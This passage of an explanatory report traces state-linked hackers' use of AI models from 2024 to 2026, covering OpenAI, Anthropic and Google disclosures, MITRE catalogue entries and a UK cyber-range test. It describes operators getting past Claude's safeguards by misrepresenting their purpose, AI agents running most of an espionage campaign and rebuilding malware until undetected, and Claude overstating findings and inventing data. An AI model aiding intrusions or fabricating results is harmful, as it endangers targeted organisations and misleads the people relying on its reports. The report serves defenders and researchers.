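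Microsoft had started from servers it already knew, which supports the first objection, so Schneier was wrong that reading chats was the only way to detect the hackers. But somebody had examined the conversations, as he said, because OpenAI could not otherwise have known that a user wanted to hide processes on a system. OpenAI also said publicly that its investigators analyse how adversaries interact with its platform and use its own models to pursue leads. Microsoft wrote that it, too, had observed Salmon Typhoon's requests for malicious code, but didn't explain whether it saw them on the hackers' servers or got them from OpenAI.

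Schneier returned to the subject in June with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. In *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*, Schneier and Raghavan (2024) addressed the objection that it is unfair to call this spying because everyone expects cloud companies to monitor their users. They argued that this expectation is part of the problem. They borrowed an idea from the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who noticed that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Each generation therefore compared the latest decline with an already depleted sea and missed how large the total loss was.

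Schneier and Raghavan argued that computer users once ran software that sent nothing back to its maker, but have grown used to programs that are always online and now accept as normal what would once have shocked them. This matters legally in the United States, where the right to privacy depends on what a person can reasonably expect. Schneier and Raghavan wanted regulators to work out what level of privacy is healthy and stop using what people currently tolerate as the baseline.

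The messaging company Threema, which has a commercial interest in privacy, shared the concern but doubted the comparison. It argued that if each generation had its own fixed baseline, older people would object to surveillance much more than younger people, and it saw no such strict pattern. It thought people of all ages were more likely adjusting to a long series of small changes, many of which come with useful new features.

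In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan explain why people accept monitoring, but they do not say whether OpenAI should have read the hackers' conversations. A company that never read its users' conversations could enforce a ban on state hackers only by blocking connections from servers it already knew they used.

### AI safety forums

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI discussed the case on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. One writer, in a post that appeared on both sites, called the announcement "very tangible evidence" of kinds of misuse that AI safety researchers had predicted, such as help with spear-phishing. The case shows that state hackers tried the models for such purposes, but the companies reported no victim, so it is not evidence that the predicted harm followed.

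One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was surprised that state hackers needed a commercial chatbot when they had their own capacity, and wondered how many of them were really "state-adjacent" groups. The i-Soon leak, days later, supported that suspicion. Skilled hackers also have dull work to do, and using a chatbot for it does not mean they needed one.

The comments on LessWrong were more suspicious. One reader remarked that all the groups came from countries at odds with the United States and none from its allies. Another raised the possibility of false-flag operations, in which hackers pose as someone else's agents, and argued that Microsoft could have been behind all five groups without OpenAI finding out. Nobody offered evidence for this, though OpenAI did rely heavily on Microsoft to identify the groups. Microsoft also described its profiles as a sample, so the absence of American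 allies from the list does not rule out use by their agencies.

### MITRE's catalogues

The disclosure directly affected the catalogues that security teams use. MITRE created an ATT&CK entry on attackers obtaining AI tools on 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after the announcement, and released it in the version that MITRE's *Updates* (2024) dates to 23 April. The detailed change log cites Microsoft's post as a source for the claim that such tools can help with reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and malware. A later copy of the entry, Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also cites OpenAI's announcement.

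At that point, MITRE put the various uses together in one broad entry rather than adopting Microsoft's list of labels. The later copy of the entry gives only one group as an example, Contagious Interview, which is neither of the Chinese groups. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks that involve AI, has a similar entry, reproduced in MITRE's *Generative AI*.

In March 2026, MITRE published a narrower entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), on attackers who ask a chatbot about people and organisations they may target. This is close to what Microsoft called "LLM-informed reconnaissance". One of the entry's two examples is Kimsuky, a North Korean group that overlaps with Emerald Sleet. The description of Kimsuky's searches for think tanks and experts closely follows Microsoft's 2024 profile. The entry again does not include Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon.

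These entries give defenders a common vocabulary but little help with prevention. MITRE notes in both that preventive controls cannot easily stop the behaviour, because it happens outside the victim's systems. For example, a company that receives a phishing email cannot see the chat in which someone drafted it. In 2026, Anthropic found that ATT&CK also still had no identifiers for AI agents that direct an attack and change course without human involvement. MITRE added more AI techniques that October (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

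## What later cases showed, 2024 to 2026

AI companies kept finding Chinese hackers among their users after February 2024. Until mid-2025 these hackers mostly asked for the same things as before, such as scripts, background research and phishing text. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using a model to carry out most of an attack, and during 2026 Google reported similar automation.

None of the companies attributed the cases described here to Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon, by name or under a known alias. The hackers involved include APT5, APT15, APT24 and APT27, which are different groups from Salmon Typhoon (APT4) despite the similar names. The lack of attribution is only weak evidence that the two groups stopped using AI. Anthropic gives hackers its own code numbers and Google uses new names such as Basin Castle, so either group could appear under a label not yet linked to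 it. The later cases show what Chinese hackers did with newer models, but not how these two groups changed.

### OpenAI's cases in 2024 and 2025

The SweetSpecter hackers, whom OpenAI described in October 2024, asked ChatGPT for help with phishing but ran their failed attack on OpenAI's employees themselves.

OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described accounts that used infrastructure related to APT5 and APT15, two groups that researchers have publicly tied to the Chinese state. The users asked for help with programs that scan servers for open connections and with a script that tries many username and password combinations. They also looked up US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground terminals, and government identity cards. These requests closely resembled those of 2023, but the hackers gave more attention to building tools.

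One user was researching how to automate a penetration test, a trial attack on a computer system. A scanning program would examine the system, a language model would read the results and propose commands, and the model would then use the output of those commands to propose the next step. This loop is the basic design of an AI agent. OpenAI did not report that the user had made the automation work or tried it on a victim.

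Some of the users also wanted help installing models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. A Chinese company makes DeepSeek and lets anyone download it, and OpenAI cannot see what a hacker asks a private copy. OpenAI saw no evidence that its own models had given the groups abilities they could not have got from public sources. It had reached essentially the same judgement in 2024, and again it did not say how much time the models had saved the groups.

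OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. The total includes scams and propaganda campaigns as well as hacking groups. OpenAI again found no new tactics or offensive capabilities in the hacking cases.

One of those cases involved Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security company Volexity calls UTA0388. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The users had ChatGPT draft phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and help with malware. OpenAI could tie this work to real attacks more closely than it had in February 2024, because someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent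 phishing messages, and some of the code resembled malware that other researchers had found.

The hackers asked for small changes of tone and regional vocabulary in their emails, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but then used a simple fixed key. OpenAI concluded that they mainly wanted to work faster and write better in foreign languages.

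### The Claude Code campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation on its platform, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

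The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run software. They built a system in which Claude split an attack into small jobs and gave them to other copies of itself. Claude could also use ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
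|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and listed hundreds of services | Gave the initial direction |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the use of the exploits |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
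| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each stage | Probably handed access to other teams |

Anthropic gave two examples of how long this took. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the combined time was at most about 14% in each example.

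Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign. It based this on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. No person could type that fast, so the evidence for automation is good. The exact percentage is less certain because Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

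The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools, and their own programming connected those tools to Claude. In that sense the campaign did not involve a new kind of attack. But if people do just 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This assumes that people would otherwise have done everything Claude did, and that checking its false claims takes little time.

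Critics wanted more evidence. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing. Anthropic also did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Readers commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) discussed a critical post that had asked for such traces. One doubted they would help much, since the hackers had used common tools. That is a fair point about defence, but the claim that the group worked for the Chinese state still rests on Anthropic's word.

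Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people read the case, because it argued that the abilities the hackers had abused also made Claude crucial for defence. But the report was also embarrassing, since Anthropic had to admit that its model had helped spies break into real organisations before its monitoring caught them.

### Google's and Microsoft's findings up to May 2026

In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were using AI-enabled malware in live operations. Some of this malware could change its behaviour while running. Google, which can see misuse of its own model, Gemini, also described a suspected Chinese hacker who had used the model at several stages of an intrusion campaign, including reconnaissance and research on phishing.

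The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* made more modest claims, reporting productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development but no breakthrough capability. The two reports are compatible, because malware that queries a language model can be new in design without doing more damage than ordinary malware.

In the March 2026 report that also discussed Emerald Sleet, Microsoft similarly found that people remained in control of the operations it observed. It also found that attackers were still in the early stages of using AI agents and were not using them on a large scale. The Claude Code campaign is consistent with this, since one group can be far ahead of the rest.

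In May, another edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for administering computers. The tool's developer had written an exception into the log-in check that wrongly trusted certain requests.

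Google was highly confident that a model, though probably not Gemini, had helped find and exploit the flaw. Its evidence was the style of the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. This is fairly good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

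Chinese groups also tried to find new flaws. UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group, used Gemini to look for weaknesses in the software of TP-Link devices. Google also saw attackers experiment with an add-on that gave Claude more than 85,000 past vulnerability reports from a Chinese website so that it would examine code more like a specialist. Google did not report that either effort produced a working attack.

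Another suspected Chinese hacker used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents recorded what they learned about the targets, chose which scanning tools to use next and tested possible weaknesses, all with little supervision. OpenAI's user had been researching roughly the same process a year earlier. Google did not say whether the hacker broke in.

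APT27 used Gemini for more ordinary programming, to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices, which hackers use to hide where their traffic comes from. Google also observed that attackers most often used models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Microsoft's Tom Burt had said something similar in 2024.

### More automation in late 2026

Google's September 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". In its fastest case, a hacker planned, built and carried out a theft of passwords and access keys in under six hours. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), AI agents researched weaknesses, scanned systems and carried out the attacks, and a dashboard organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

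Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* mentioned the six-hour figure right after describing China-linked hackers. But SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that investigators had traced the theft to a suspected financially motivated attacker. The case shows what agents could do in practice, but it is not evidence about Chinese spies.

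Google's findings about Chinese groups were more varied, with some hackers evidently still using models as assistants while others tried to automate whole attacks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reported that one group was experimenting with a system to automate both breaking into networks and the steps that follow. Basin Castle, another Chinese group, used language models to profile important targets, write and translate phishing messages, create malware and fix problems with commands inside a victim's network. Apart from creating malware, these uses are nearly the same as those disclosed for Charcoal Typhoon in February 2024.

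Google also found hackers linked to China installing AI models on cloud systems they had broken into. This gives them free computing power. It also reduces outside monitoring, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026). An AI company has no account to close when a hacker runs a downloaded model on a victim's server. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to Morris.

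The same week, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a group of Chinese-speaking operators that Anthropic called GTG-10007. The group was probably based in Changsha and had targeted about fifty organisations. Lead AI agents divided work among many others, and saved records let the operators resume a campaign where they had left off. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military and government websites.

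Some of the attacks succeeded. The group took students' personal data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group's members mainly developed the automated system, used its output and stepped in during intrusions. Anthropic found that they concentrated this hands-on work on victims inside China.

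The group's search for new flaws differs most clearly from what was reported in 2024. AI agents took apart the software of network and security devices, proposed possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and revised them until they worked on copies in the group's laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. GPT-4 had done poorly at such work in OpenAI's tests, so the hackers of 2023 could not have got this kind of help from it.

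CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) credited the exploit work to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic had identified two of the operators as undergraduates but described a larger team with parallel lines of work. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

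Anthropic called the operation espionage and said the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but did not call this group state-sponsored. The group may have resembled i-Soon, whose staff sometimes broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. However, Anthropic identified no buyer, and the focus on Chinese victims would be odd for a foreign intelligence service.

The report's clearest state-linked case involved a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-20006 and connected with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that researchers tie to the Russian state. GTG-20006's automated agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, but this automation made those tools much easier to replace. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations.

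Anthropic wrote that AI had carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations it described. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that people often acted as overseers. Anthropic had chosen its most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical misuse, so these examples of how far some hackers had gone don't show how common such automation was.

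Google went further in November with a *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold," which described attackers deploying frameworks of several agents. A companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promoted a Google security product that uses Gemini against such attacks. Like Microsoft in 2024, Google was selling protection from the threat it described. But its account of the trend agrees with that of Anthropic, a competitor working from separate records.

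### What the strongest models can do in tests

These cases show what hackers did, which depended on the models they could access, the safeguards in place and their own skill. Tests measure what a model can do under chosen conditions, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range is a simulated company network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way to break in, and both models did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

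Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, while a hacker using OpenAI's public service would have to get past refusals and monitoring. Nobody was defending the network, and a real company's security staff might notice the intrusion and block it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, but its effect is harder to judge because they might have succeeded without it, but more slowly.

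OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, a level above "High", and the institute said its result supported that rating.

The hackers in the published cases were mostly using weaker models than these. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, in the period its September report covers, and said that safeguards greatly reduced these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. If hackers gain similar abilities without the safeguards, cost is unlikely to stop them. I-Soon allegedly charged at least $10,000 for a single email inbox, about 60 times what it typically cost to have GPT-6.2 Astra take over the simulated network.
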